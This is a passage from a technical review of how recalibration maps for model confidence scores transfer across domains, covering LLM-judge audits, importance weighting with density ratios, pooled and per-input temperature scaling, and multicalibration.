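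The label-shift correction was the only method that made scores worse on average, and it also made them worse on the second model's answers (+0.043, with 59% of transfers made worse). Because the correction worked on the artificial label shift, the paper concludes that natural changes of task are not label shift. However, noise in the estimates from 16 scores may account for part of the harm.

### Predicting a failure in advance

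In the audit, the accuracy gap between source and target was only weakly related to how much Platt scaling changed the Brier score, so a developer could not rely on it to spot a bad transfer. The correlation was 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55), and it fell to 0.09 on answers from the second model. Afrin and Shihab measured the gap on different answers from those they used to test the map. Using the same answers for both would have raised the correlation to 0.44, because the same chance errors would then have affected both quantities.

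The Brier score of the raw scores on the 16 labelled target answers was a better guide than the accuracy gap. When it was high, the Brier score after recalibration also tended to be high, for both answering models. For judges left out of the fit, predictions from a model that combined this measurement with others had a rank correlation of 0.39 with the outcome, compared with 0.20 for the accuracy gap alone.

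The lower bound on calibration error can also be used as a test, which rejects a recalibration map when its error exceeds a chosen tolerance with 95% confidence. In simulations with a tolerance of 0.10, the test never rejected a map whose error was within it. But it detected none of the failing transfers with up to 256 labels in each domain, 2% with 512 and 13% with 1,024.

The detection rate is low because the safety margin is large. The test estimates the lower bound from the labelled answers and subtracts this margin to allow for sampling error. With 1,024 labels per domain, the margin is about 0.33, so the test rejects the map only if the estimate exceeds 0.43. With 16 labels per domain, the margin is 2.67, which is more than the largest possible accuracy gap of 1. The test therefore rejected nothing in the real audit, although the same 16 target labels were enough to fit the best temperature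 in the table.

### Small samples and weak judges

Each map was fitted on only 24 answers, so some of the harm may come from overfitting rather than the change of task. Overfitting cannot explain all of it, because Platt scaling did much better when fitted on 16 target answers than on 24 source answers, with a Brier score 0.084 lower. For temperature scaling, the same difference was only 0.024, which is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure.

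The audit cannot fully separate the two causes, because a noisy source map may transfer worse than a precise one. It does not show how a Platt map fitted on thousands of source answers would have performed. The test sets were also small, so a few answers could decide whether a transfer counted as harmful. Across ten repeated splits of the data, the average benefit ranged from 0.019 to 0.060 for source-fitted Platt scaling and from 0.125 to 0.168 for source-fitted temperature scaling, so temperature scaling had the larger average benefit in every split.

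Most of the judges were also weak, with a mean AUROC of 0.611, only modestly better than chance, even though they could see a reference answer. Better judges gained less from recalibration maps fitted on a source task. The four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters had a mean raw Brier score of 0.299, and source-fitted Platt scaling raised it by 0.018 on average and harmed 55% of transfers. The same method raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's Brier score by 0.052 from a raw score of 0.232. Platt scaling fitted on 16 target labels lowered that model's raw score by 0.052 and harmed none of the 56 transfers.

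When a model's raw score is already good, recalibration has less room to improve it and more room to harm it, so the large average gains in the table probably do not carry over to stronger models. The evidence for this is thin because the judges included only one frontier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken.

### When a borrowed map helps

Two other experiments tested models' confidence in their own answers, whereas the judges graded another model's. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) transferred recalibration maps between GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and GSMHard, a harder version. The confidence score was the average probability of the tokens in the final answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, this score was close to 1 on both sets, but the model got 82% of the GSM8K problems right and only 35% of the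 GSMHard ones. Before recalibration, its ECE was 0.166 on GSM8K and 0.622 on GSMHard.

Recalibration maps fitted on GSM8K reduced the ECE on GSMHard by 0.209 with isotonic regression and by 0.083 with temperature scaling, though they didn't lower confidence scores enough on these harder problems. Maps fitted on GSMHard raised the ECE on GSM8K by 0.189 with isotonic regression and by 0.213 with temperature scaling, because they lowered confidence scores so much that the model became underconfident.

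A simple calculation shows when to expect each result. Let b be the average overconfidence, meaning the mean score minus the accuracy. Suppose a map lowers every score by b_source, when an overconfident target needs a reduction of b_target. The average error changes from b_target to |b_target − b_source|, so the borrowed map helps only if

0 < b_source < 2 · b_target.

For Llama, the rule predicts that transfer helps only from easy to hard problems, because 0.166 is less than twice 0.622, but 0.622 is more than twice 0.166. The rule also predicts the direction of the effect for a second model, Qwen3-4B, in three of four cases. In the fourth, temperature scaling from hard to easy problems, ECE fell slightly, by 0.011, instead of rising. The rule is approximate because real recalibration maps do not subtract a constant. It still fits the early image results, where corruption generally made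 overconfident networks more overconfident and a temperature fitted on clean images corrected too little.

Recalibration maps can fail even more badly when the model changes. Ma and colleagues fitted a temperature of 3.90 for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, while the best value for Llama was 1.82. Using Qwen's temperature for Llama on the same problems raised the ECE from 0.166 to 0.824. The 0.824 figure equals Llama's accuracy, so it is the ECE that would result from giving every answer zero confidence. Too high a temperature can have this effect when applied to the logits of all possible tokens, because it spreads probability over a very large vocabulary.

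Even a recalibration map fitted and used on the same benchmark can fail for some of its topics. Fedorova and colleagues fitted one map to all of PopQA and measured the squared calibration error within each topic. The average across topics fell from 0.274 to 0.041, but the worst topic only improved from 0.748 to 0.436, a typical error of 66 percentage points. Fitting corrections by topic reduced the worst topic's error to 0.090.

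### Borrowed maps that beat native ones

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, report a more favourable result for Platt scaling. Their method corrects a confidence score and then rewrites the answer with words such as "probably" to match it. Three language models rate how confident the new wording sounds, and the expected calibration error (ECE) compares these ratings with accuracy. They fitted a Platt map on the first 30% of each of three question-answering benchmarks and tested each map on all three, using five models and three kinds of confidence score. The average ECE fell for every combination of source benchmark, target benchmark and confidence score.

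In 5 of the 18 transfers between different benchmarks, a map from another benchmark reduced ECE by more than the target benchmark's own map. For example, when agreement among samples was the confidence score, a map from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, reduced ECE on MMLU by 62%, compared with 50% for MMLU's own map. A map from SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test, reduced it by 30%.

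Yeh and colleagues attribute this to the size of the overconfidence, which was 0.177 on MMLU and 0.326 on TruthfulQA. They argue that MMLU provided too little signal for fitting its own map, while TruthfulQA produced a map with a stronger correction in the right direction. The average score was too high on all three benchmarks, which helps explain why transfer worked at all. In Afrin and Shihab's audit, the judges' scores came from tasks that differed more in accuracy, and each map was fitted to far fewer examples.

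Weak overconfidence is a less convincing explanation for a native map losing to borrowed ones. When the score was the confidence expressed by the wording of the original answer, overconfidence on MMLU was only 0.049, the lowest in the study. If the explanation were right, borrowed maps should have done especially well there, but they reduced ECE by 22%, compared with 38% for the native map. They did beat the native map on the study's other measure, which heavily penalizes wording that sounds firmly confident in a wrong answer.

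Two features of the experiment's design could also explain the result. First, the native maps came from the first 30% of each benchmark, not a random sample. If the questions were grouped by subject, as they often are in MMLU, the native map also had to transfer to new subjects. Second, the rewriting added errors. With agreement among samples, the average ECE was 0.06 after Platt scaling but about 0.15 after rewriting. If the new wording tended to sound too confident, a map that lowered the scores too far could have cancelled part of that error. The experiment is good evidence that maps can transfer between overconfident benchmarks, but not that a borrowed map is better than one fitted on a representative sample of the target.

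ECE can also stay low on a new domain even when the confidence score no longer separates right answers from wrong ones well. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* tests BERT, an older language model, trained to mark names in company filings. On financial news, its AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.63, but its ECE improved from 0.10 to 0.07. Only 39% of the names it marked in the news articles were correct. A developer who checked only ECE would have concluded that the confidence scores had transferred well.

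## Importance weighting with density ratios

Under covariate shift, the mix of questions changes, but the model's accuracy on each kind of question stays the same. The labelled source examples therefore still contain the accuracies needed to fit a target map, but in the wrong proportions. Importance weighting corrects the proportions by giving more weight to source examples whose inputs are more common in the target than in the source. This requires labelled source examples but only unlabelled target inputs.

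### The weighting identity

The weight of an input x is the density ratio

w(x) = P_target(x) / P_source(x).

Let s(x) be the score, g a recalibration map and ℓ a loss on single predictions, such as log loss. Then

E_target[ℓ(g(S), Y)] = Σ_x P_target(x) Σ_y P(y | x) · ℓ(g(s(x)), y)

= Σ_x P_source(x) · w(x) Σ_y P(y | x) · ℓ(g(s(x)), y)

= E_source[w(X) · ℓ(g(S), Y)].

The second line replaces P_target(x) with w(x) · P_source(x). The third follows because P(y | x) is the same in both domains. The target loss thus equals a weighted source loss for every map g, so the map that minimizes one also minimizes the other. To find the best temperature for the target, a developer takes n labelled source examples and minimizes

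(1/n) Σ_i w(x_i) · ℓ(g_T(s_i), y_i)

over T. Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, derived this result for recalibration, and it applies equally to Platt scaling. It gives the best map of the chosen type, which can still be miscalibrated if that type is too rigid.

In the earlier example, every history and chemistry question had a score of 0.80, and the model got 90% of the history questions and 70% of the chemistry questions right. The source was an even mix, and the target was 10% history and 90% chemistry. The weights are therefore 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for history and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for chemistry. With 50 source examples of each kind, of which 45 and 35 are correct, the weighted accuracy is

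(0.2 × 45 + 1.8 × 35) / (0.2 × 50 + 1.8 × 50) = 72/100 = 0.72,

which is the true accuracy on the target. An unweighted fit leaves the temperature at 1, while the weighted fit gives about 1.47, which turns 0.80 into 0.72. The corrected score is right for the target as a whole, though it is still too low for history questions and slightly too high for chemistry questions.

### Effective sample size

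Weighting has a cost in precision. In the example, half of the source examples carry 90% of the weight, so the estimate is noisier than a plain average of 100 target examples would be. The effective sample size measures this loss:

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

The formula for n_eff comes from comparing variances. If each outcome has variance σ², a weighted average has variance σ² · Σ w_i² / (Σ w_i)², and a plain average of m outcomes has variance σ²/m. These are equal when m = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i², which is n_eff. Here n_eff = 100² / (50 × 0.2² + 50 × 1.8²) = 10,000/164 ≈ 61, so the weighted average of the 100 examples has about the same variance as a plain average of 61.

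The effective sample size falls sharply when the target consists mainly of something rare in the source. If only 2 of the 100 source questions were about chemistry, each of those two would have a weight of 45, and the whole set would count as about 2.5 examples. The weighted average would still be correct on average over many such samples, but any single estimate would depend almost entirely on the answers to those two questions.

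### What the identity assumes

The derivation has four premises, and changes to the same example show what happens when each one fails.

*The chance of each label given the input must be the same in both domains.* Suppose this fails, and the model gets only 50% of the target's chemistry questions right. Its target accuracy is then 0.54, but the weighted estimate is still 0.72. Better weights cannot correct the estimate, because the model's accuracy on chemistry is different in the source examples.

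Importance weighting requires the source to cover the target. Suppose the target questions are 50% law, 40% chemistry and 10% history, but the source contains no law questions. The model gets 40% of the law questions right, and its accuracy on the whole target is 0.57. Weighting can use only the chemistry and history examples, so it gives 0.74. True weights average 1 over the source when it covers the target, so their average of 0.5 here is a warning sign. But developers often rescale weights to average 1, which hides it.

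Importance weighting assumes that the weights are correct. In the original example, weights of 0.5 and 1.5 would give an accuracy of 0.75, a partial correction. Larger errors can make the results worse than skipping recalibration. When Pampari and Ermon added increasing amounts of random noise to true weights, weighted recalibration eventually did worse than the raw scores.

*The input determines the score.* Afrin and Shihab note that the input must include any random seed that affects the score. If a developer changes the prompt or model version between source and target, the same question can get a different score, and reweighting the questions will not correct this.

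Failure of importance weighting is weak evidence of conditional shift, because poor coverage, a badly chosen density-ratio model or too few examples can cause the same failure.

### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

Nobody knows the density of questions in either domain, but the weights need only the ratio of the two densities, and a classifier can estimate it. The developer mixes source and target inputs, labels each with its domain, and trains a classifier to output c(x), the probability that x came from the target. With n_source and n_target inputs, Bayes' rule gives

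c(x) / (1 − c(x)) = [P_target(x) / P_source(x)] × (n_target / n_source),

and therefore

w(x) = (n_source / n_target) × c(x) / (1 − c(x)).

With equal numbers of inputs from each domain, the weight is the odds that the input came from the target. In the example, the correct probability that a question came from the target is 0.64 for chemistry and 0.17 for history, so the weights are 1.8 and 0.2.

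Because the weight depends on the odds, the domain classifier must itself be calibrated. If the true probability is 0.90, the weight should be 9, but an overconfident output of 0.99 gives a weight of 99. The classifier's AUROC would not reveal this error. Recalibrating the classifier requires no answer labels, because the developer already knows which domain each input came from. But calibration alone is not enough, because a classifier that outputs 0.5 for every input is calibrated on an even mixture, yet it gives every example a weight of 1 and does not correct for the shift.

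Density ratios are hardest to estimate when the domains are far apart. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) illustrates this with two normal distributions of standard deviation 1, centred on m and −m. Their true density ratio is exp(2mx), which is finite everywhere. But if the two samples don't overlap, a logistic classifier can separate them perfectly, and its fitted slope grows without limit instead of settling near 2m. In experiments in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020), classifiers typically estimated ratios well when the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are, was below about 20 nats. Above that, the estimates were often severely inaccurate, and increasing the data exponentially improved them only linearly.

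Some alternatives avoid the classifier or limit its errors. *KMM-CP* (2026) uses kernel mean matching, which chooses weights so that the average features of the source match those of the target. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) compares one distribution with an even mixture of both, which replaces w with 2w/(w + 1). This ratio never exceeds 2, but using it as a weight corrects only part of the shift. In the running example, it gives an accuracy of 0.74 with an effective sample size of about 74.

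### Weighted recalibration in 2020

Three groups applied these ideas to recalibration in 2020. Most of their tests used image classifiers that are now old and small, so the figures are dated, but they show which parts of the method worked.

Pampari and Ermon tested the identity with weights they knew exactly. They took pairs of classes from CIFAR-10 and changed the class ratio, for example from 1:4 in the source to 4:1 in the target, which makes the weights 4 and 1/4. With this shift, ordinary temperature scaling had a target ECE of 0.124. Weighted temperature scaling lowered it to 0.030, close to the 0.027 from fitting on target labels.

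Estimated weights were less reliable. On Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects in four styles, Pampari and Ermon tested all 12 transfers between styles. Weighting improved Platt scaling in 11 of them and tied in the other, but it improved temperature scaling in only 6. One explanation is that Platt scaling has more parameters, so it had fit the source more closely and left more for weighting to correct.

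Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, accounted for errors in the weights by minimizing an upper bound on calibration error in the target domain. The bound has one term for the weighted squared error of the predictions and another for the squared error of the domain classifier. They minimized the terms in turn, first training the domain classifier and correcting it with its own temperature, then fitting the main model's temperature with the resulting weights.

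The bound multiplies the domain classifier's error by (1 + U)⁴, where U is the largest possible weight. This factor is about 61 for U = 1.8 and 10,000 for U = 9. To keep the weights small, Park and colleagues also train a new set of features to predict the label while making source and target hard to tell apart. The table gives the target ECE in per cent, averaged over ten runs. MNIST and USPS contain handwritten digits, and SVHN contains house numbers from street photographs. In the last row, the source is camera photographs of office objects and the target is Amazon product pictures.

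| Source → target | Raw scores | Temperature scaling | With weights | With weights and learned features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| USPS → MNIST | 42.4 | 36.9 | 7.7 | 10.6 |
| MNIST → SVHN | 60.0 | 10.3 | 25.5 | 8.6 |
| Camera → Amazon | 35.1 | 66.2 | 65.9 | 21.3 |

Weights alone helped greatly when transferring from USPS to MNIST, but in the opposite direction they raised the ECE of temperature scaling from 12.2% to 15.9%. From MNIST to SVHN, they more than doubled it. Park and colleagues found that most source examples there had weights near zero, so the result depended on a few examples whose weights varied widely between runs. On the office objects, nearly all the gain came from the learned features, which gave an ECE of 21.4% without weights.

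Making the domains look alike can hide the differences that the weights are meant to correct for. In the history and chemistry example, features that concealed the subject would make source and target identical, every weight would be 1, and the estimated accuracy would return to 0.80. Also training the features to predict the label discourages this, but only for distinctions that help predict the label on the source.

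*Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2020) proposed TransCal, which chooses the temperature that minimizes a weighted estimate of ECE. One of its two devices for stabilizing the estimate replaces each weight w with w^λ, where λ ranges from 0 (no weighting) to 1 (full weighting). In the running example, λ = 0.5 gives an accuracy of 0.75 and an effective sample size of 80, compared with 0.72 and 61 for full weights. Lowering λ therefore gives up some of the correction to reduce variance. According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), the best compromise depends on things a developer does not know, such as the severity of the shift and the accuracy of the estimated ratio.

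The other device is a control variate, a quantity with a known average that helps remove chance errors. True weights should average 1. If they average 1.1 in a sample, and high weights tend to go with high estimated error, the estimate is probably too high. TransCal subtracts the expected excess, then makes a similar adjustment using the model's accuracy on the source.

On nine Office-Home transfers, average ECE was 26.8% for the raw scores, 19.8% for the method of Park and colleagues, 16.8% for temperature scaling and 13.5% for TransCal. Fitting on target labels gave 6.2%. Removing TransCal's control variates raised its ECE to 18.6%, worse than temperature scaling, while removing the exponent raised it to 14.5%, so reducing variance mattered more than the exponent in this test.

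Wang and colleagues also tested calibration on text, using sentiment classification of Amazon reviews in four product categories. Over the 12 transfers, average ECE was 16.7% for the raw scores, 9.2% for temperature scaling, 5.9% for TransCal and 2.2% for calibration with target labels. TransCal beat temperature scaling in ten transfers, tied in one and lost in one. Reviews of books and kitchen appliances use many of the same words for praise and complaint, so these transfers are easier than one from mathematics to summarization.

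TransCal's weighted estimate of ECE can be biased even with perfect weights, because the weighting identity applies to losses averaged over individual predictions, while ECE takes the absolute value of averages within bins. TransCal also chooses λ together with the temperature to minimize the estimated error, so it can select weights that make the error look small rather than weights that make the estimate accurate.

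### Matching accuracy at each score

Dong et al. (2026) propose Expectation Consistency Loss, which trains the classifier to meet their condition for transfer without using density ratios. The condition is that inputs with the same score have the same average chance of being correct in both domains.

1. Train an extra output layer on source labels to estimate the chance of each label given the input.
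2. Group source and target inputs into bins by confidence score.
3. In each bin, average the extra layer's estimates separately for source and target.
4. Add the difference between the two averages to the training loss, giving more weight to bins that are common in the target.

Dong and colleagues trained image classifiers on two of the three digit datasets and tested them on the third. With SVHN as the target, a small network's ECE was 61.9% without correction, 61.3% with temperature scaling, 63.7% with TransCal and 21.5% with the new loss. In a transfer from photographs to sketches with 1,000 classes, a large vision network's ECE fell from 55.8% to 32.7% with TransCal and to 12.9% with the new loss. The new loss still left much of the error, since calibration with target labels reduced ECE to 1.0% and 1.5% in these two cases.

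The method avoids extreme weights, but its extra layer learns only from source labels. If the layer's estimates are wrong for unfamiliar target inputs, the two averages can agree while the true accuracies differ. The method also requires retraining the classifier, so developers cannot use it on a language model they can access only through an outside company's interface. Its tests on real data used only images.

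### The overlap dilemma for text

With language models, a developer has to decide which features of a question to base the weights on. P(Y | X) is most likely to stay the same across domains if X is the full text, which contains the most information about what makes a question hard. But almost no text occurs in both domains, and Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, call it infeasible to estimate a density ratio from raw text. A coarse description, such as the question's subject, gives plenty of overlap but may omit what determines correctness, which can turn a covariate shift into a conditional shift.

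Statisticians face the same dilemma when they estimate a treatment's effect without an experiment. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that recording more about each patient makes it more plausible that the data include every relevant difference between treated and untreated patients. The extra information also makes it easier to predict who was treated, which leaves fewer comparable patients in the two groups. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) shows that requiring a bounded density ratio becomes more restrictive as the number of variables grows.

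Embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, are a common compromise. Lin, Li and colleagues train a domain classifier on embeddings to build weighted prediction sets, but they point out that typical embeddings have 384 to 1,024 dimensions and can still give very uneven weights. To see why, suppose an embedding has 384 independent, normally distributed coordinates, each with a mean 0.2 standard deviations higher in the target than in the source. With one coordinate, the best possible domain classifier has an AUROC of only 0.56, and weighting reduces the effective sample size by 4%. With all 384, the AUROC is 0.997, and it takes about 4.7 million source examples to get one effective example.

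These figures are only illustrative, because real coordinates are correlated. The divergence in this example is 7.7 nats, well within the range where classifiers typically estimate ratios accurately. A better estimate of the ratio would not solve the problem, because the true weights are too uneven.

*Clipping* caps the largest weights so that a few examples cannot dominate, but it moves the fit back towards the unweighted one. Wang and colleagues rejected clipping because the right cap varies between tasks and is hard to set in advance. Clipping also cannot create overlap between domains. In Afrin and Shihab's audit, the clipped weights were nearly equal even though the domain classifier separated the tasks almost perfectly. A high effective sample size therefore does not show that the domains are alike. The domain classifier's AUROC on inputs held out from its training is a better check.

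*Dropping irrelevant features* can restore overlap without reducing accuracy. Suppose 90% of source questions and 10% of target questions are in capital letters, and capitalization is unrelated to subject or correctness. Including capitalization in the weights would cut the effective sample size in the running example from 61 to about 7.5 without changing the expected estimate. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition for dropping information safely. The representation must be sufficient, meaning that once it is known, the rest of the input provides no further information about the label.

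Jiao and colleagues first train a representation to retain information about the label and then weight source examples by the density ratio of that representation. Unlike Park and colleagues, they do not force the two domains to look alike. Among four versions of the procedure, the one with both steps had the highest average accuracy on six datasets, but the tests did not measure calibration. A representation trained on source labels may also miss something that affects correctness only in the target domain.

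*Weighting on the score alone* gives the greatest overlap, because scores are single numbers between 0 and 1 and most values occur in both domains. The weight is then P_target(s) / P_source(s). But this is valid only if accuracy at each score is the same in both domains, and in that case a map that is correct on the source is already correct on the target. In the history and chemistry example, every question has a score of 0.80 in both domains, so every weight is 1 and the estimated accuracy stays at 0.80.

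Score weights can still help when the map is too rigid to fit the whole range of scores, because they make it fit best where target scores are common. Weighting improved Platt scaling in this way under Afrin and Shihab's artificial covariate shift. A flexible map with enough data would gain little from the weights.

For language models, a more promising choice is to base the weights on the score and a few features that predict correctness, such as subject, question format or the number of reasoning steps. A developer can test features on labelled source data. If history and chemistry questions with the same score differ in accuracy, the weights should include subject, whereas a feature such as capitalization can be left out if it makes no such difference. This test cannot assess a feature that never varies in the source data, and no choice of features provides weights for a subject that the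 source lacks.

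## Calibrators fitted on several domains

Reweighting requires unlabelled inputs from the target domain, but developers often have to choose a recalibration map before they have any. Labelled data from several other domains can partly compensate. A developer can pool the domains and fit one temperature, predict a separate temperature for each input, or require calibration within many groups of inputs at once (multicalibration).

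### One temperature for a pool of domains

The simplest method merges the labelled examples from all available domains and fits a single temperature to them. Gong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift*, call this set-level calibration. They justify it with a bound on how far the log loss ℓ on the pool can differ from the log loss on the target at any given temperature:

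|target loss − pool loss| ≤ √(Var(w) · E_pool[ℓ²]).

Here w is the density ratio between target and pool, and the bound assumes covariate shift. A varied pool is more likely to contain inputs like the target's, which keeps w close to 1. Suppose the pool is an even mix of history and chemistry questions, and the target is 10% history. Adding an equally large domain that is 20% history to the pool lowers the variance of w from 0.64 to 0.27.

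Because log loss is convex in 1/T, a temperature fitted on data pooled from several domains lies between the lowest and highest of the temperatures that are best for each domain separately. It can therefore suit a target domain only if that domain's own best temperature is within this range.

Gong and colleagues also propose two variants that use the content of an image. The cluster-level method groups the pooled images into eight or nine clusters by their features inside the network, fits a temperature to each cluster, and gives a new image the temperature of the nearest cluster. The regression method fits a linear function that predicts a cluster's temperature from its average features, so it can also extrapolate beyond the clusters.

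They tested all three on Office-Home, training a classifier on one style of picture, fitting temperatures on two others and testing on the fourth. They also tested on DomainNet, which has 345 kinds of object in six styles, using two for training, three for fitting and one for testing. The table gives the average target ECE in per cent.

| Temperature fitted on | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
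| None (raw scores) | 8.7 | 17.0 |
| The classifier's training domains | 10.5 | 16.9 |
| Pool of other domains | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Nearest cluster in the pool | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| Regression on clusters | 6.9 | 9.3 |
| Target labels | 3.9 | 2.0 |

Pooling removed more than half of the avoidable error, but some of that gain may come from fitting on a style the classifier had not trained on, rather than from using several styles. The regression probably did worse on DomainNet because nine clusters give only nine points to fit a function of hundreds of features. In Afrin and Shihab's audit of language models as judges, a pooled temperature also did slightly better than one fitted on a single task, though it used seven times as many labels.

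### A temperature for each input

A single temperature fitted on pooled data from several domains can be well calibrated for the pool as a whole but miscalibrated within the individual domains. Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022) demonstrate this in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* using ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of distortion at five intensities, which makes 76 domains when the clean images are included. For one network, the average expected calibration error within the domains used for fitting was 6.9% before recalibration and 7.0% after pooled temperature scaling. Their own method reduced it to 3.9%.

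1. Fit a separate temperature T_k to the labelled examples of each domain k.
2. Compute the network's internal features for every example, and label the example with its domain's T_k.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the temperature from the features.
4. For a new input, predict a temperature from its features and divide its logits by that number.

The method doesn't need a domain label for the new input. Its regression uses every example, whereas the one by Gong and colleagues uses only cluster averages. Because the temperature varies between inputs, the method can also change the order of confidence scores, which can change AUROC.

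The table gives ResNet-50's average ECE, in per cent, on domains that Yu and colleagues left out when fitting the calibrators. RxRx1 contains microscope images of cells from separate experiments, and GLDv2 contains photographs of landmarks held by separate clients.

| Dataset | Domains for fitting | New domains | Raw scores | Pooled temperature | Predicted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 31 | 45 | 6.87 | 5.70 | 4.55 |
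| RxRx1 | 4 | 14 | 26.22 | 13.78 | 5.25 |
| GLDv2 | 30 | 14 | 11.36 | 10.75 | 9.76 |

ImageNet-C is the least demanding test of transfer, because the fitting domains were the clean images and the weakest and strongest distortions, and the new domains had only intermediate ones. RxRx1 is better evidence, since its new domains were separate experiments and the gain was much larger. On all three datasets, the predicted temperature worked better than the pooled one on more than half of the new domains and slightly worse on the rest. More flexible regressions made little difference.

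Yu and colleagues bound the error on a new domain by the sum of four terms: a weighted average of the errors on the old domains, half the distance between the new inputs and a mixture of the old ones, the error that the best single calibrator would make on both the new domain and that mixture, and a term for sampling error. The third term can be large under conditional shift, and a developer cannot measure it without labels from the new domain.

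### Multicalibration and its transfer theorem

Multicalibration comes from research on fairness, where the aim was to stop a predictor from being accurate on average but wrong about particular groups of people. A predictor f is multicalibrated if, for every group g in a chosen collection and every score v,

E[Y | f(X) = v, X in g] = v.

The groups can overlap. Fedorova and colleagues use a common algorithm that starts from any existing score. For each combination of group and score, it multiplies the share of examples by the squared gap between score and accuracy. It then finds the combination with the largest product, replaces its score with its accuracy, and repeats until every group's error is within a tolerance. Each correction lowers the Brier score on the fitting distribution by exactly that product.

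In the history and chemistry example, the algorithm replaces the shared score of 0.80 with 0.90 for history and 0.70 for chemistry, which lowers the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.15. The new score depends on the subject as well as the original score, whereas an ordinary recalibration map uses only the original score.

Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, use a more general definition, in which functions h take the place of groups. For outcomes of 0 and 1, it requires that

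|E_source[h(X, f(X)) · (f(X) − Y)]| < α, for every h in a class H.

Transfer follows from the weighting identity. Take a covariate shift with density ratio w, and let h be w(x) when f(x) = v and zero otherwise. Then

E_source[h(X, f(X)) · (f(X) − Y)] = P_target(f(X) = v) · (v − E_target[Y | f(X) = v]).

If H contains this h, the left side is smaller than α in absolute value, so the right side is too. The right side is the calibration gap at score v on the target, multiplied by the frequency of that score. The developer does not need to know w, and the bound holds for the same predictor on every target whose density ratio is in the class.

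An earlier result, from *Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022), concerns the average outcome in a new population instead of accuracy at each score, and requires only multiaccuracy, meaning a small average error in each group. According to *HappyMap* (2023), the resulting estimate is competitive with the best reweighting in the class, even though the developer has seen no target data. Ye and Li extend the theory to density ratios that the class can only approximate. The extra error on the target is then at most proportional to the distance between the true ratio and the closest one in the class.

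The theorem is easy to check with two groups. If a fraction p of the target is history and the rest is chemistry, the density ratio from a source split evenly between the two is 2p for history and 2(1 − p) for chemistry. For any p, this is a weighted sum of the two group indicators. At p = 0.8, the average multicalibrated score is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.86, which equals the accuracy. At p = 0.1, both are 0.72. Importance weighting fitted a single score of 0.72, which is correct only at p = 0.1. Averaging also does not enlarge small errors in the multicalibrated scores. If they were 0.92 and 0.69, the average would be off by at most 0.02 for any p.

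The guarantee is weaker for rare groups. If the target consists entirely of a group that makes up a share P(g) of the source, the density ratio is 1/P(g) on that group, and the bound on average error becomes α/P(g). With α = 0.01 and a share of 5%, the bound is 0.20. Importance weighting has the same problem, because its effective sample size is small when the group is rare. In both cases, the remedy is more labels from the rare group.

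The guarantee also fails when the mix of questions within a group changes. Suppose half the chemistry questions require a calculation, and the model gets 50% of those right and 90% of the others. Its accuracy on chemistry as a whole is 70%. If the target domain contains only calculation questions, the score of 0.70 is 20 points too high. To prevent this, the developer would need a separate group for calculation questions.

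In simulations by Ye and Li, corrections barely reduced the errors within groups when the algorithm did not have access to the features that defined those groups. When shifts depended nonlinearly on the inputs, corrections from decision trees worked much better than constant or linear ones. Ye and Li therefore recommend building likely shifts into the class of corrections when they are known, and otherwise using a flexible class such as trees. Flexible classes can overfit, so the algorithm has to stop early.

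Like importance weighting, multicalibration does not handle conditional shift, where the distribution of outcomes given the input changes. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) relaxes this limitation by letting the groups used for calibration depend on the outcome as well as the input.

### Calibration on every domain as a sign of stable features

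Disagreement between domains can show that a model relies on a relationship that will not hold in a new domain. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that predicts lung cancer from patient records. Smoking causes the disease, and the disease causes infections visible on an X-ray. Both relationships hold in every hospital. Marks that technicians put on the X-ray may also correlate with the diagnosis, but that correlation differs between hospitals.

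Suppose the marks agree with the diagnosis 90% of the time in one hospital and 80% in another, while the infections agree 75% of the time in both. A classifier that follows the marks with a confidence of 0.85 is calibrated on the pooled data but miscalibrated in each hospital. One that follows the infections with a confidence of 0.75 is less accurate but calibrated in both. If a third hospital uses marks differently, so that they agree with the diagnosis only 10% of the time, the first classifier fails badly and the second is unaffected.

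Wald and colleagues prove that calibration on every training domain can rule out reliance on such unstable features. Their main theorem assumes

- a linear classifier,
- features that are normally distributed given the label,
- more than twice as many training domains as unstable features, with enough variety among them,
- exact calibration on each domain, with unlimited data,
- no hidden variables, and no direct effect of the domain on the label.

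Under these premises the classifier gives the unstable features no weight and stays calibrated on every new domain of the same kind, including those far from any mixture of the old ones. The premises require many domains, at least 21 for ten unstable features and at least 769 for a text embedding with 384 features, if all were unstable. Wald and colleagues regard the theory as motivation for using the method in practice rather than a full justification.

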